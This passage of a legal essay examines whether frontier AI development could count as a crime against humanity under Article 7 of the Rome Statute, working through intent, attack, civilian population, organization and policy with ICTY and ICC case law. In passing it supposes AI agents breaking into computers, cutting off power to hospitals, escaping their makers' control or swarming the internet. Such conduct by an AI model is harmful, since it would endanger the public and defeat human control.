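Article 30, the Statute's general rule on intent, covers both a consequence that the accused wants and one that he knows "will occur in the ordinary course of events". For example, a man hides a bomb on a cargo plane for the insurance money. He would prefer the pilot to survive, but he knows that the pilot will die if the bomb goes off as planned, so under Article 30 he intends the death. By contrast, a haulier who sends out a lorry with worn brakes knows that the driver might crash but expects him to get home. The haulier is reckless, and Article 30 does not treat any resulting deaths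 as intended.

The state of mind that lawyers call *dolus eventualis* falls between these cases. A person sees that harm may follow and does not want it, but accepts that it may happen and goes ahead. Many European systems count this as a form of intent. If the Court did too, the leaders in Case A would face greater legal risk, because they have publicly described the harm and gone ahead anyway.

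The Court's judges at first seemed willing to accept *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a possible harm and accepts it. In 2007, when pretrial judges sent the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga to trial for using child soldiers, they read Article 30 as including it. If the risk was substantial, they thought, a court could infer that the accused had accepted the harm from his decision to go ahead. If the risk was low, he must have clearly or expressly accepted the harm. Even under this broad reading, a developer who put the chance of catastrophe at a few per cent could argue that he had not accepted that outcome, because he had spent his career trying to prevent it.

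Another panel disagreed in its June 2009 decision to send Bemba to trial, holding that Article 30 excludes both *dolus eventualis* and recklessness. The judges relied partly on the article's use of "will occur" rather than "may occur", and partly on the drafting history, since negotiators had considered a provision on recklessness and dropped it. On their reading, the accused must have been practically certain that the consequence would follow unless something unexpected prevented it.

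The Court's appeal judges settled the matter in December 2014, when they upheld Lubanga's conviction. His lawyers had complained that the trial judges used the language of risk. The appeal judges reasoned that the Statute cannot demand absolute certainty about the future, because nobody can have it, so they required "virtual certainty" instead. They gave no percentage, but in ordinary use the phrase does not cover a danger that will probably never materialize.

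The older tribunals accepted a less culpable state of mind. The judges in Kayishema would have convicted a defendant who knew that his act was likely to cause serious mental suffering and was reckless about whether it did. The judges in Karadžić also accepted knowledge that suffering was "likely". A prosecutor might cite these cases to show that international law has long punished reckless cruelty, but the Court must apply its own Statute first, and Article 30 leaves little room for their standard.

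McKinnon's remark that every existing international offence requires intention is too broad, and some of the exceptions are within the Statute's system. Under the Elements of Crimes, a person who recruits a child under fifteen need only have been in a position where they "should have known" the child's age. Commanders can also be liable for crimes by subordinates that they should have known about. These exceptions help the defence more than the prosecution, because they show that the drafters could lower the standard when they wanted to, and the Elements of other inhumane acts contain no such exception for the suffering inflicted.

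The word "intentionally" in Article 7(1)(k) might even raise the standard. The pretrial judges in Bemba's case held that the phrase "intentional infliction" in the definition of torture excludes the part of Article 30 that relies on knowledge, so the torturer must mean to inflict the pain. If judges read "intentionally causing" the same way, knowing for certain that people will suffer would not be enough. The charge based on fear would then fail even if the leaders were sure that their work was terrifying people, because they do not build AI systems in order to frighten anyone.

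The opposite reading is at least as plausible. Under the general introduction to the Elements, Article 30 applies wherever the Elements do not specify a mental state, and they specify none for the infliction of suffering under Article 7(1)(k). Case Matrix Network's *Art. 7(1)(k) Crime against humanity of other inhumane acts* accordingly treats the requirement as met if the accused either meant to cause the suffering or was aware that it would occur. The fear charge would survive only if the judges adopted this reading.

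### A 10% chance of killing everyone

After Coxon resigned, Amrith Ramkumar, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, told PBS News Hour that one of Anthropic's top scientists had put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Ramkumar was summarizing the scientist's view, and he stressed that people who make such estimates are very uncertain. But the figure is useful for testing the law. Suppose a chief executive sincerely believes there is a 10% chance that his next system will kill all eight billion people alive and a 90% chance that it will kill nobody.

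Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives the expected number:

0.10 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000,000

That is roughly ten times the number of people who died in the Second World War. The figure reflects both how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is, so someone deciding whether to fund AI safety research, or whether to ban the project, has good reason to take it seriously.

The figure of 800 million deaths does not describe anything the executive has inflicted, because either everyone dies or nobody does, and in Case A nobody has. It also does not show that he knew deaths would occur in the ordinary course of events. He believes the system will probably be safe, and a 10% risk is far from virtual certainty.

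A much smaller crime shows how little the expected number of deaths matters under Article 30. Suppose a manufacturer knowingly sells a contaminated medicine to 100 people, each of whom independently has a 10% chance of dying from it. The expected number of deaths is only 10, but the chance that everyone survives is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If the manufacturer understands these figures, he is virtually certain that somebody will die, though he doesn't know who. He therefore intends those deaths under Article 30, even though he wants only the money.

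| | Contaminated medicine | Dangerous AI system |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 100 | 8 billion |
| Chance of death for each person | 10% | 10% |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 800 million |
| Chance that nobody dies | About 0.003% | 90% |
| Virtually certain that somebody will die? | Yes | No |

Each person faces the same danger in both cases, but the patients' risks are separate, while everyone faces the AI risk together. As a result, the manufacturer who expects ten deaths has the intent for murder, and the executive who expects 800 million does not. A critic could fairly call that perverse. The law's defenders would say that intent is supposed to measure how closely a person has tied himself to a particular harm. Legislatures that want to measure danger use endangerment offences, under which the executive's conduct could be far worse than the manufacturer's.

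A prosecutor might try to establish virtual certainty by combining repeated risks. If a company built one such system every year, and each carried a separate 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 65% after ten years and 99% after 44. An executive who planned to continue indefinitely would then know that a catastrophe was virtually certain. But in practice no executive commits to such a plan. An executive would say that he expects each system to teach his engineers how to make the next one safer, and that he would stop if the danger grew. The calculation also assumes that the risks are independent, but ten safe systems in a row might be evidence that the original estimate was too high.

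The accused's own belief matters most, because Article 30 concerns what he was aware of. If he sincerely disagreed with experts who all thought catastrophe was virtually certain, he would lack the necessary intent, but he would have it if he privately thought catastrophe was virtually certain and told investors otherwise. Coxon wrote that he heard executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they softened in public. Emails and meeting notes could therefore matter more than speeches, though they would have to show that the accused thought catastrophe was virtually certain, not just that he was alarmed.

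If Article 7(1)(k) applied to anyone who "seriously endangered" human life, the prosecutor could use the executive's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction to prove knowledge. He is not certain that anyone will die, but given his estimate, he is certain that people are in danger. Because Article 7(1)(k) instead requires the accused to have inflicted harm intentionally, the defence can use the same estimate to show that he expected everyone to live.

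## Whether AI development can be an attack on a civilian population

Even if a judge accepted the argument about fear and found that the leaders in Case A had committed an inhumane act against the people they frightened most, that would not be enough to convict them of a crime against humanity. The act must also have been part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, and the leaders must have known of that attack. Lostal Becceril and colleagues consider these contextual elements the most complex part of the crime.

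### What an attack consists of

An attack need not involve soldiers or weapons. In 2002 the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal, the ICTY, ruled that it "encompasses any mistreatment of the civilian population". They were upholding the convictions of Dragoljub Kunarac and two other Bosnian Serb soldiers for crimes including rape and enslavement around Foča. In the case of Momčilo Krajišnik, a leading Bosnian Serb politician, other judges at the tribunal included measures that injured nobody physically. They listed curfews, checkpoints, house searches and the dismissal of Muslims and Croats from their jobs as parts of the attack, alongside killings and detention camps.

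Case Matrix Network also quotes the 1998 Akayesu judgment, in which the Rwanda tribunal held that an attack could involve no violence. The judges gave as examples a system of apartheid and pressure on a population "to act in a particular manner", if orchestrated on a massive scale. People could therefore take part in an attack through office work. If any mistreatment is enough, forcing the whole world to live with a risk of extinction might qualify.

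But the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals worked under statutes that did not define an attack. Under the Rome Statute's definition, only the acts listed in Article 7(1) count. Apartheid still counts because it is on the list. Pressure on a population counts only if it takes the form of a listed act, such as torture or unlawful imprisonment.

In *The Prosecutor v. Dominic Ongwen* (2021), trial judges at the International Criminal Court interpreted "course of conduct" in the definition of an attack as a series or overall flow of events, rather than a collection of random or isolated acts. They interpreted "multiple commission of acts" as requiring a minimum number of acts, but did not give a figure.

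Case A does not reach any minimum, because a project that inflicts no suffering or injury is not a listed act, however often it is repeated. A larger danger would not change this, because only acts that people have committed count under the definition, not what might follow from them.

A prosecutor could try to supply the missing acts with the break-ins in Case B. According to Case Matrix Network, judges at the Court have allowed prosecutors to prove an attack with acts besides the ones they charge. But Article 7 does not list breaking into computers, so an intrusion would count only if it caused someone great suffering and met the other conditions of an inhumane act.

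The argument about fear is stronger on this point. If it succeeded, each person the leaders had driven into serious mental illness would be a victim of a listed act, and enough proven cases would satisfy "multiple commission". The charge would then depend on the scale and organization of the conduct and on whether the leaders had directed it at civilians.

### Why a possible catastrophe is not "widespread"

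"Widespread" and "systematic" describe the attack as a whole, so one defendant's part in it can be small. The ICTY judged how widespread an attack was partly by the number of victims. The judges in Ongwen referred to the number of "targeted persons" and added that neither numbers nor geography alone should decide whether an attack is widespread.

Judges assess the scale of an attack by looking at the people it has reached. Critics might say that no attack in history compares with endangering eight billion people, but that figure is the number of people a disaster might reach. The ICTY identifies the population under attack and then examines the means, methods, resources and result of the attack on it. For example, the judges who tried the Yugoslav general Momčilo Perišić found the attack at Srebrenica large in scale because it affected about 35,000 people who lived in the area.

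The Court's pretrial judges took the same approach in the case against William Ruto, later Kenya's president, over the violence after the country's 2007 election. They found the attack widespread because the burning, injuries and killings in four places were among the worst in the country. They also found too little evidence that the attack had continued after 16 January 2008. Many people in those places presumably still feared more violence, but their fear did not prolong the attack. The case ended in 2016 without a conviction.

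A single act can sometimes be evidence that an attack was widespread. Case Matrix Network's list of ways to prove this includes "the singular effect of an inhumane act of extraordinary magnitude". The act must still have had an effect, as the release of a deadly pathogen in a city would.

In May 1946 the legal committee of the United Nations War Crimes Commission considered which crimes deserved the attention of other states. In a passage that the ICTY quoted, it chose those that by their magnitude, number or pattern "endangered the international community or shocked the conscience of mankind". Critics accuse AI companies of something close to endangering the international community, but the committee was sorting crimes that people had already committed. An underlying crime was still needed, and the danger made it an international concern.

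### Why corporate planning is not "systematic"

The judges in the case of Goran Jelisić, a Bosnian Serb who murdered prisoners in Brčko, said that the involvement of high-level authorities and the use of considerable financial resources could help to show that an attack was widespread or systematic. A frontier AI company has a great deal of money and plans its work carefully, and its most senior people approve the budgets and release dates.

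Those judges, however, were describing the features of violence against a particular community. The ICTY considers an attack systematic if the violence is organized and unlikely to have happened by chance. In Ruto's case, the pretrial judges relied on evidence that coordinators had picked out the houses of a rival party's supporters, and that the attackers had arrived together from several directions, burned the houses with petrol, and set up roadblocks to catch anyone who fled.

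A systematic attack is organized to hurt people, whereas an AI company organizes research. An airline also organizes its flights, but its timetable would not prove that deaths in a crash were systematic. The catastrophe that critics fear is a loss of control, which would happen in spite of the company's plans. Evidence of careful planning would prove that the company meant to build the system, but not that anybody had organized the harm.

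### Who the target is

The attack must also be "directed against" civilians. Kunarac and the other defendants argued that the non-Serbs of Foča had suffered from a legitimate military operation, as "collateral damages". The ICTY rejected this argument. It held that civilians must be "the primary rather than an incidental target of the attack", and that in Foča they were. To decide this, judges consider such things as:

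- the means and methods of the attack, and the crimes committed during it;
- who the victims were, how many there were, and whether the attackers discriminated against a group;
- how much resistance the attackers met;
- how far they took the precautions that the laws of war require.

The Court uses the same test. In Ongwen's case, the judges had little difficulty applying it to his rebel group, the Lord's Resistance Army, whose fighters repeatedly attacked camps for displaced people in northern Uganda. Its commanders regarded the civilians living there as government supporters and routinely declared that they should be killed.

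The rebels' larger aim was to fight the government, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that hurting civilians was an attacker's final goal. Hurting civilians does not have to be the only goal either, since the ICTY found that the operation that captured Srebrenica also had a military purpose. AI executives therefore could not defend themselves merely by saying that they wanted profit or scientific progress.

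The rebels attacked civilians as a way of fighting the government, whereas an AI company does not need to endanger anyone to sell its products. Those products would sell just as well if they were safe, and probably better.

One of the Rome Statute's war crimes is "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians, and another is launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive incidental harm to them. Article 7, which requires an attack "directed against" a civilian population, resembles the first and has no equivalent of the second. This makes it hard to argue that "directed against" includes harm that is only a side effect.

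The test can be difficult to apply in a war, where fighters and civilians mix. In 2016, two of the three judges trying Vojislav Šešelj, a Serbian nationalist politician, thought the evidence pointed to street fighting between armed forces, with some civilians involved, and found no proof of an attack on the civilian population. Appeal judges overturned that finding in 2018. Both panels accepted that there had been violence but disagreed about its target. Case A involves no violence, so that disagreement could not arise.

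### Whether everyone can be a "civilian population"

Another objection is that humanity is too large and varied to be "any civilian population". The pretrial judges in Kenyatta's case noted that the phrase had earlier been interpreted as "groups distinguishable by nationality, ethnicity or other distinguishing features". Humanity as a whole is not distinguishable in this way because it includes everyone.

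This objection is weaker than it looks, because the same judges accepted that a population can be a group with a shared political allegiance, even if the attackers only imagine that allegiance. The victims' nationality is irrelevant. A few soldiers do not stop a population from being civilian, and soldiers make up well under 1% of humanity. The ICTY also held that an attack need not reach everyone in an area, but it set no upper limit on the number of people attacked.

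If a doomsday cult released a plague to kill everyone, it would be absurd for its leaders to escape Article 7 because they had targeted people of every nationality. The phrase "any civilian population" can probably cover all of humanity, provided that someone is targeting it.

In the case of the Bosnian Croats Dario Kordić and Mario Čerkez, the judges said that a victim of such an attack suffers because of "his membership of a targeted civilian population". The cult's victims would die because they were human and the cult wanted humans dead, whereas people in Case C die because they happen to live where the electricity and water failed.

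Critics may reply that people who don't care whom they kill are little better than people who deliberately target civilians. The Yugoslavia tribunal came close to agreeing in the case of Milan Martić, a leader of the Serb rebels in Croatia. In May 1995 he ordered attacks on Zagreb with rockets that scattered small bombs and were too inaccurate to hit a particular target in a city. They killed seven people and injured about two hundred. The judges treated this as an attack on civilians, whether or not there were military targets in Zagreb. An AI system that its makers cannot control seems similar to a weapon that cannot be aimed.

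But Martić had the rockets fired into a crowded city. He may not have cared which people they hit, but he knew they would hit somebody, so he had in effect chosen the city as his target. The leaders in Case A think their system may hurt nobody, and they hope so. Indifference to a possible accident is ordinary recklessness, and it does not show that anyone has been targeted. A company's poor safety work might be relevant to the ICTY's question about precautions, but only after the prosecutor had shown an attack.

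### Imposing a risk without consent

The critics' best reply is that imposing the risk is itself the attack. The world's population never consented to the risk, and people cannot escape it by refusing to use the products. The companies know for certain that they are exposing everyone. The distinction between primary and incidental targets also comes from war, where the enemy's army is the obvious main target. An AI company has no enemy, so the public must be the primary target of whatever it does. Risking people's lives against their will would then be mistreatment of a civilian population.

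This is serious as a moral complaint. It also answers the point that the leaders would die with everyone else, because someone who risks his neighbours' lives along with his own still needs their permission.

The reply fails under Article 7, partly because a lack of consent does not turn a risk into one of the listed acts. Lack of consent makes sex rape and can make surgery mutilation, but in both cases the perpetrator does something to a particular person's body. Somebody who objects to a danger has a stronger complaint than somebody who accepts it, but neither has yet suffered the injury that Article 7(1)(k) requires.

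Exposing people to a risk without their consent does not make them a target. Motorists impose a small risk on pedestrians who never agreed to it, and coal-fired power stations impose a larger one on people who breathe their smoke. These people are incidental to the conduct, even though no enemy is involved, because the journey or the electricity would be just as useful if nobody were exposed. The danger from AI may be vastly greater, which is a good reason to regulate or ban its development. But if exposure without consent were enough, ordinary traffic would count as directed against pedestrians, and only its smaller scale would keep it outside Article 7.

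The critics' reply would be stronger if a company used the danger to the public as leverage, for example by threatening to release an uncontrollable system unless governments repealed a law. Such a threat would resemble the pressure on a population that the judges in Akayesu's case had in mind. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the threat had caused great suffering or serious injury, but could much more easily show that the company had directed its conduct at civilians.

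### Knowledge of the attack

The accused must also know that there is an attack on civilians and that their own act is part of it. According to the ICTY, they do not have to share the purpose of the attack and may take part for purely personal reasons. In Case D, an executive who sold the government a system only for the money could not use that motive as a defence if he knew that soldiers were using the system to find their victims.

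Judges usually infer knowledge of an attack from the circumstances. Case Matrix Network quotes a list of such circumstances from the Blaškić trial, including the political background, the accused's position, the gravity of the violence and how widely people knew of it. Krnojelac, the prison warden in Foča, admitted knowing that the town's mosques were being destroyed and that most non-Serbs had been driven out by the end of August 1992. The judges who tried Milan and Sredoje Lukić for crimes in the Bosnian town of Višegrad thought the two men "could not have avoided knowing" of such a large attack by their own community. In each case the attack was happening around the accused, and the judges had to decide whether he was aware of it.

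The public warnings by AI leaders concern something that may happen in the future, so they do not by themselves show knowledge of an attack. Under Article 30, knowing of a circumstance such as an attack means being aware that it exists. For example, a landlord who thinks there is a 10% chance that his building will burn down does not know of a fire.

The ICTY held in Kunarac that it is enough if the accused at least took "the risk that his acts were part of the attack". This may help the critics, because it sounds like recklessness and AI leaders do take risks. On the most natural reading, however, the accused must still know that there is an attack, and the risk concerns only whether his own acts are part of it. For example, a guard might know that the army is expelling a minority, suspect that his prisoners are there for that reason, and beat them without asking. The leaders in Case A differ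 from this guard because the violence they risk has not begun.

The International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes require knowledge or intention and do not mention taking a risk. When an attack is still "emerging", it is enough that the perpetrator intended to further it, because the first killer in a planned massacre may not be able to know of an attack that has barely begun.

Describing the race to build more powerful AI as an emerging attack on everyone would make the prosecutor's task harder. The prosecutor would have to prove that the leaders meant their work to help bring about an attack, rather than that they knew of one.

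## Whether an AI programme involves a policy to attack civilians

Under Article 7(2)(a), crimes against civilians amount to an attack only if they carry out or further a State's or organization's policy "to commit such attack". Supporters of the charge against AI developers treat a company's decision to keep building more powerful systems as that policy. A large private AI company probably is an organization that can have such a policy. But its policy is to build AI, not to attack civilians, even if the work is extremely dangerous.

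### Which groups count as an organization

Neither the Statute nor the Elements of Crimes defines "organization". This hardly mattered in the Court's early years, because the first cases came from long armed conflicts in which government forces, rebels and other armed groups had allegedly attacked civilians (Chaitidou 2014, *The ICC Case Law on the Contextual Elements of Crimes Against Humanity*). What counts as an organization became an urgent question in November 2009, when the Prosecutor asked to investigate the violence that followed Kenya's 2007 election. Ordinary civilians, who were seen as linked to political parties, had committed the crimes in different places over about two months.

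On 31 March 2010 two of the three pretrial judges allowed the investigation. They held that a group's formal nature and level of organization should not decide the matter, and that what counts is whether the group is capable of acts that infringe basic human values. Halling (2010), in *Push the Envelope*, an article in the *Leiden Journal of International Law*, lists the factors they thought relevant:

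- whether the group has a responsible command or an established hierarchy;
- whether it has the means to carry out a widespread or systematic attack on civilians;
- whether it controls part of a state's territory;
- whether crime against civilians is one of its primary purposes;
- whether it expresses an intention to attack civilians, openly or by implication;
- whether it belongs to a larger group that meets some or all of these criteria.

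The judges did not require a group to meet every one.

The third judge, Hans-Peter Kaul, dissented. Because the Statute puts the word "organizational" next to "State", he concluded that an organization must share some of a State's characteristics. In his view, it must have a common purpose, last for a prolonged period, and have some kind of hierarchy, including a policy-making level. It must also be able to impose its policy on its members and punish those who disobey, and have the means to attack civilians on a large scale. Mobs and criminal gangs would generally fall short. Kaul did not doubt that terrible crimes had happened in Kenya, but he thought they were a matter for Kenyan courts.

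In March 2014 the judges who convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, held that an organization does not have to resemble a State. They asked whether the group had "sufficient resources, means and capacity" to bring about the attack, and structures efficient enough to coordinate it. This standard was not very demanding, since the fighters had no single name, identified leader or clear chain of command, according to the blog post *Some Thoughts on the Katanga Judgment* (2014).

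The International Criminal Court adopted the Katanga definition in Ongwen in 2021. The Lord's Resistance Army met it easily because it had four brigades, divided into battalions and companies, whose commanders kept in touch by high-frequency radio. Its fighters also generally obeyed its leader, Joseph Kony.

The capacity test is logically weak because a prosecutor must already prove that an attack took place, and any group that carried out an attack had the capacity to do so. The post on Katanga argues that this makes the separate requirement of an organization irrelevant. David Lazar, commenting below the post, thought this went too far, because the judges also looked for the ability to act together and coordinate, which relates to how the group is structured.

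Judge Kuniko Ozaki tried to repair the test when the Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba in March 2016. (Appeal judges overturned his conviction two years later for other reasons.) In a *Separate Opinion of Judge Kuniko Ozaki* (2016), she warned against "simply reasoning backwards" from an attack to an organization. She started from dictionary definitions and from the UN convention against transnational organized crime, and proposed that an organization must have, at a minimum:

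1. three or more people;
2. an existence that extends beyond the period in which they formed and carried out the policy;
3. a particular aim or purpose, "whether it is criminal or not";
4. a certain structure.

Hierarchy, territory and resources could also be relevant, depending on the case. Ozaki's criteria exclude a short-lived mob, but they do not require an organization to resemble a State.

### Whether an AI company is an organization

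| Test | What a group needs | A large AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya majority (2010) | Capability to infringe basic human values | Probably meets it |
| Kaul's dissent (2010) | State-like features, including control over members and the means for a large-scale attack | Meets much of the list, but does not govern anyone |
| Katanga (2014), followed in Ongwen (2021) | Resources and coordination sufficient for an attack on civilians | Probably meets it |
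| Ozaki (2016) | Three or more people, duration, a purpose and a structure | Meets it |

Ozaki's criteria for an organization are the easiest for a prosecutor to meet. An AI company has many employees, a stated mission and a management structure, and it lasts for years. One of the dictionaries she cites defines an organization as a body of persons "such as a union or corporation". It would not matter that the company's purpose is lawful.

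Under the Katanga test, the prosecutor would have more to prove in Case A than in an ordinary prosecution. Judges usually know that a group could attack civilians because it did, but the leaders in Case A have attacked nobody, so the prosecutor would need independent evidence of capacity. The break-ins of 2026 are useful evidence that AI agents can get into other people's computers. Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents might take over the internet is weak evidence that a company could coordinate an attack, because he was describing a system that nobody can steer. Still, a company that can build such agents could presumably direct more controllable ones at a hospital or a power grid if it chose to.

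A water company also has the capacity to attack civilians, since it could poison a city, and so do many chemical manufacturers. If capacity is enough, many respectable businesses are organizations under Article 7. Being an organization is not an offence, so this result is not absurd, but the rest of the definition must then distinguish the guilty from the innocent.

Two of the Kenya majority's six factors favour treating an AI company as an organization, since it has a hierarchy and probably the means to carry out a widespread or systematic attack. Three point the other way, because it controls no territory, does not exist to commit crimes and has expressed no intention to attack anyone. The sixth, whether the group is part of a larger one that meets some or all of these criteria, might matter if the company worked closely with a government. Judges who treated capability as decisive would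 probably still count the company as an organization.

A frontier AI company partly fits Kaul's list, because it has a board that makes policy and can dismiss an engineer who refuses to follow it. But Kaul meant the list to identify bodies that act like a State, and being able to dismiss employees is not the same as governing them. A court that followed Kaul would probably exclude today's AI companies, though it might include one if AI gave it the kind of concentrated power that Altman described to the Security Council.

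Technology also makes it harder to defend Kaul's assumption that only a body with State-like features could carry out such a policy. Halling mentions the poet Abba Kovner, who led a plot after the Second World War to poison city water supplies and kill six million Germans. Others discovered the plot before the conspirators had released most of the poison. If it had succeeded, it would have been strange to say that the plotters were too few, or too unlike a government, to commit a crime against humanity. A small group with a sufficiently capable AI system could one day kill on a similar scale.

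No settled precedent exists for a company acting on its own policy. In the recorded lecture *ICC Statute Article 7(2)(a)* (2017), Robinson, a Canadian law professor who took part in the Rome negotiations, observes that prosecutions have historically concerned attacks by states or armed groups. Business people have been convicted as participants. For example, American judges at Nuremberg convicted executives of the chemical company IG Farben over slave labour, but the policy of enslavement belonged to the German state. Robinson asks whether a biker gang or a corporation could qualify as an organization under the article, but does not answer directly. He prefers the Kenya majority's broader view to Kaul's, and thinks that a criminal syndicate that killed a thousand people in one attack might have committed a crime against humanity.

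A group of AI agents could not itself be the organization under Ozaki's definition, which requires people, as do the dictionary definitions she relied on. The Court can also try only human beings. In Case B, many agents might divide up the work and pursue a common goal, which looks a little like a structure with a purpose. But if they attacked civilians on a plan that no person had made or encouraged, there would be no organization in the legal sense behind it. The company would be an organization, but the plan would not be its policy.

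### A policy to commit the attack

A policy under Article 7 can be quite informal. In Tadić's trial, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a policy need not be written down or formally adopted, and that judges may infer it from the way the crimes occurred. Robinson explains that "policy" is a term of art for a course of action adopted as expedient. He regrets the word because it makes people imagine a board of directors approving a proposal.

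Some of the Court's judges have applied the policy requirement too formalistically. In 2013 they postponed deciding whether to try Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Côte d'Ivoire, for attacks on his opponents' supporters after an election. They wanted to know about the meetings at which his side had adopted the policy, and how it had communicated the policy. Robinson thinks they already had plenty of evidence of a policy, including preparations, instructions and statements by the attackers. Later decisions have been less formalistic.

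An AI company would have the paperwork that those judges wanted. Its board minutes, budgets and release plans would show who decided to build a system, when they decided it and how staff learned of the decision. A prosecutor could use these records to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company had a policy, but not that the policy was to attack civilians.

Because an attack consists of the acts listed in Article 7(1), the policy must be to murder people, torture them, inflict great suffering on them or commit some other listed act. The Elements also require the State or organization to "actively promote or encourage" the attack. A company that plans to train a larger model promotes the training, but it does not promote a disaster that results from the training if its leaders hoped to avoid one.

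The owner of an ammunition factory in the middle of a town may know that it could explode and keep it there to save money. He is reckless towards his neighbours, but his policy is to make ammunition, not to attack them. If he instead arranged an explosion to drive out a minority living next door, he would have a policy to attack them, even if the factory, the danger and the number of deaths were the same.

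A policy of exposing humanity to a risk of extinction would not meet the requirement, because exposure to a risk is not among the acts listed in Article 7(1), though the description may be morally fair. The argument about fear has a similar problem. If the inhumane act is causing severe mental suffering, the company would need a policy of causing it. Some critics suspect that executives advertise the danger because it makes their products look powerful. Even if they are right, executives who exaggerate a danger to impress investors are not aiming to cause severe mental suffering.

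Gbagbo's case shows that a ruthless plan may not amount to a policy of attacking civilians. The judges eventually sent him to trial, but in 2019 a majority acquitted him before the defence had presented its case. The prosecutor had argued that Gbagbo's circle planned to keep him in power, if necessary by attacking civilians. Some three thousand people died in the crisis, yet the majority found that the evidence did not establish such a policy. Similarly, a prosecutor who showed that AI executives would do almost anything to win a commercial race would still have to prove that their plan included an attack on civilians.

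### Replies that critics could make

A critic might argue that the policy requirement is meant to exclude waves of unconnected crimes, so it should be easy to satisfy where the harm plainly has one source, as it would if a single company's system caused the deaths. Robinson gives the example of South Africa in the late 1990s, which had tens of thousands of murders. They were widespread, but most were committed by unconnected individuals, and hardly anyone would call each of those murderers guilty of a crime against humanity.

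This reply uses only half of Robinson's explanation. He says that a thread must connect the crimes, and he finds it in a State or organization "instigating, directing, or encouraging" them. The deaths in Case C have a common cause, as deaths in an earthquake do, but nobody directed or encouraged the killing. Case A has no deaths from which to infer a policy, so the lenient rules of proof that Robinson defends would not help establish one.

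Famine is a harder comparison. Suppose a government seizes grain to pay for imported machinery, learns that villagers are starving as a result, and keeps seizing it. Although the government has no particular wish to kill the villagers, a judge might reasonably conclude that it had come to accept their starvation as part of its policy. In 2003 the legal scholar David Marcus argued that international law should expressly make it a crime for officials to recklessly continue policies after learning that they are causing mass starvation.

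The famine comparison could matter if an AI system began to kill people and the company kept it running. The judges in Katanga accepted that a policy may develop during an attack, so a company's innocent aims at the start would not rule one out. But the officials in the famine ignore deaths they know about, while the leaders in Case A know only that people might die.

### Governments that do nothing, or encourage the race

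Since Article 7 also covers State policies, a critic might look to governments instead. Many have declined to regulate frontier AI, and the American government has promised to encourage the technology. The relevant rule is in a footnote to the Elements, which Chaitidou reproduces. It begins by describing a policy that has "a civilian population as the object of the attack", which a State or organization would normally carry out by acting. In exceptional circumstances, it may do so through:

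> "a deliberate failure to take action, which is consciously aimed at encouraging such attack"

Inaction alone does not prove that such a policy exists.

If a mob is burning the homes of a minority and the interior minister orders the police to stay in their barracks so that the mob can finish, the minister is using inaction to promote the attack. The footnote would not apply if the police stayed away because they were frightened, badly led or short of fuel. Halling cites the German scholars Kai Ambos and Steffen Wirth, who read the wording of the Elements as excluding mere toleration of an attack.

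A government that leaves AI companies alone because it believes regulation would slow growth, or because their lobbyists persuaded it, is harder to defend morally than one that has never heard of the danger, but the legal result is the same. Neither has consciously aimed at encouraging an attack, and in Case A there is no attack to encourage.

Official neglect can kill many people without amounting to a policy to attack civilians, as the explosion in the port of Beirut on 4 August 2020 shows. Lebanese authorities had left about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate in a warehouse for years, despite warnings from other officials, and the explosion killed more than two hundred people. Prosecutors in Lebanon have pursued officials over the deaths. But to establish a State policy under Article 7, a prosecutor would have to show that officials left the chemicals there in order to encourage an attack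 on the people of Beirut.

A government that subsidizes the race by giving companies money, land or electricity is acting, so the footnote's limits on inaction do not help it. But it "actively promotes" the development of AI, not an attack. The same is true of a president who tells the United Nations that his country will encourage superintelligence and not restrain it. A prosecutor could prove that an official knew the race raised the probability of catastrophe and still be unable to show that the official wanted an attack or set out to bring one about.

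The answer would change with the government's purpose. Suppose officials discover that a company's AI agents have begun cutting off electricity to hospitals in a rebellious province. They could stop it, but they order the national cyber agency to do nothing because the damage is useful to them. That could be the kind of deliberate failure to act that the footnote describes. If they paid the company to continue, that would be active encouragement, and the prosecutor would not need to rely on the footnote.

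The footnote refers to organizations as well as governments, so the same reasoning applies to a company that spends too little on safety. An inadequate safety team may be strong evidence of recklessness, but on its own it cannot prove that the company had a policy of attacking civilians.

### The dispute over the requirement

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether crimes against humanity should require a policy. The most influential argument against the requirement is in a footnote to the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2002 appeal judgment on Dragoljub Kunarac and his fellow Bosnian Serb soldiers. The judges wrote that past practice "overwhelmingly supports" the view that customary international law, the unwritten law that arises from what states consistently do and accept as binding, has no such requirement. They cited the Nuremberg Charter, the trial of Adolf Eichmann in Jerusalem and other national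 cases. They said proof of a policy could still help to show that an attack was systematic or directed at civilians, but a prosecutor could prove those things in other ways.

Robinson reports that the scholars William Schabas, Cherif Bassiouni and Claus Kress have criticized the footnote because the authorities it lists do not support the conclusion. According to Halling's notes, Schabas found that the judges had included Canadian decisions that Canada's own Supreme Court had overruled on this point. The Yugoslavia tribunal claimed to apply customary law when it required no policy, but the Rome Statute, which is meant to codify customary law, requires one.

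Whether a court treats policy as evidence or as an element of the crime may make little practical difference. Opinio Juris' *The Humaneness-side of Humanity* (2013) discusses research by Marjolein Cupido, who found that the Yugoslavia tribunal treated policy as evidence and the International Criminal Court treats it as an element, but that they apply it in much the same way. At the Yugoslavia tribunal, policy was the main indicator that an attack was systematic.

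Halling proposes deleting the policy requirement from the Statute, arguing that it lets perpetrators of very serious crimes escape international justice and makes the Statute inconsistent. In Jelisić's case, the appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that genocide does not legally require a plan or policy, so in theory one person acting alone could commit it. It is hard to see why the law should be stricter about crimes against humanity, which many people regard as less serious. Article 17 would still exclude cases that are not grave enough.

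Schabas defends the policy requirement, suggesting that a State policy may be the best way to distinguish international crimes from those that national courts should handle. Robinson defends it more modestly. He wants something to screen out unconnected crimes, thinks courts should make the requirement easy to prove, and acknowledges good arguments on both sides. A practical objection to deleting the requirement is that a court that can try only a few people at a time has little use for a wider definition, particularly if national courts can deal with killers who act without an organization.

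### Whether deletion would reach Case A

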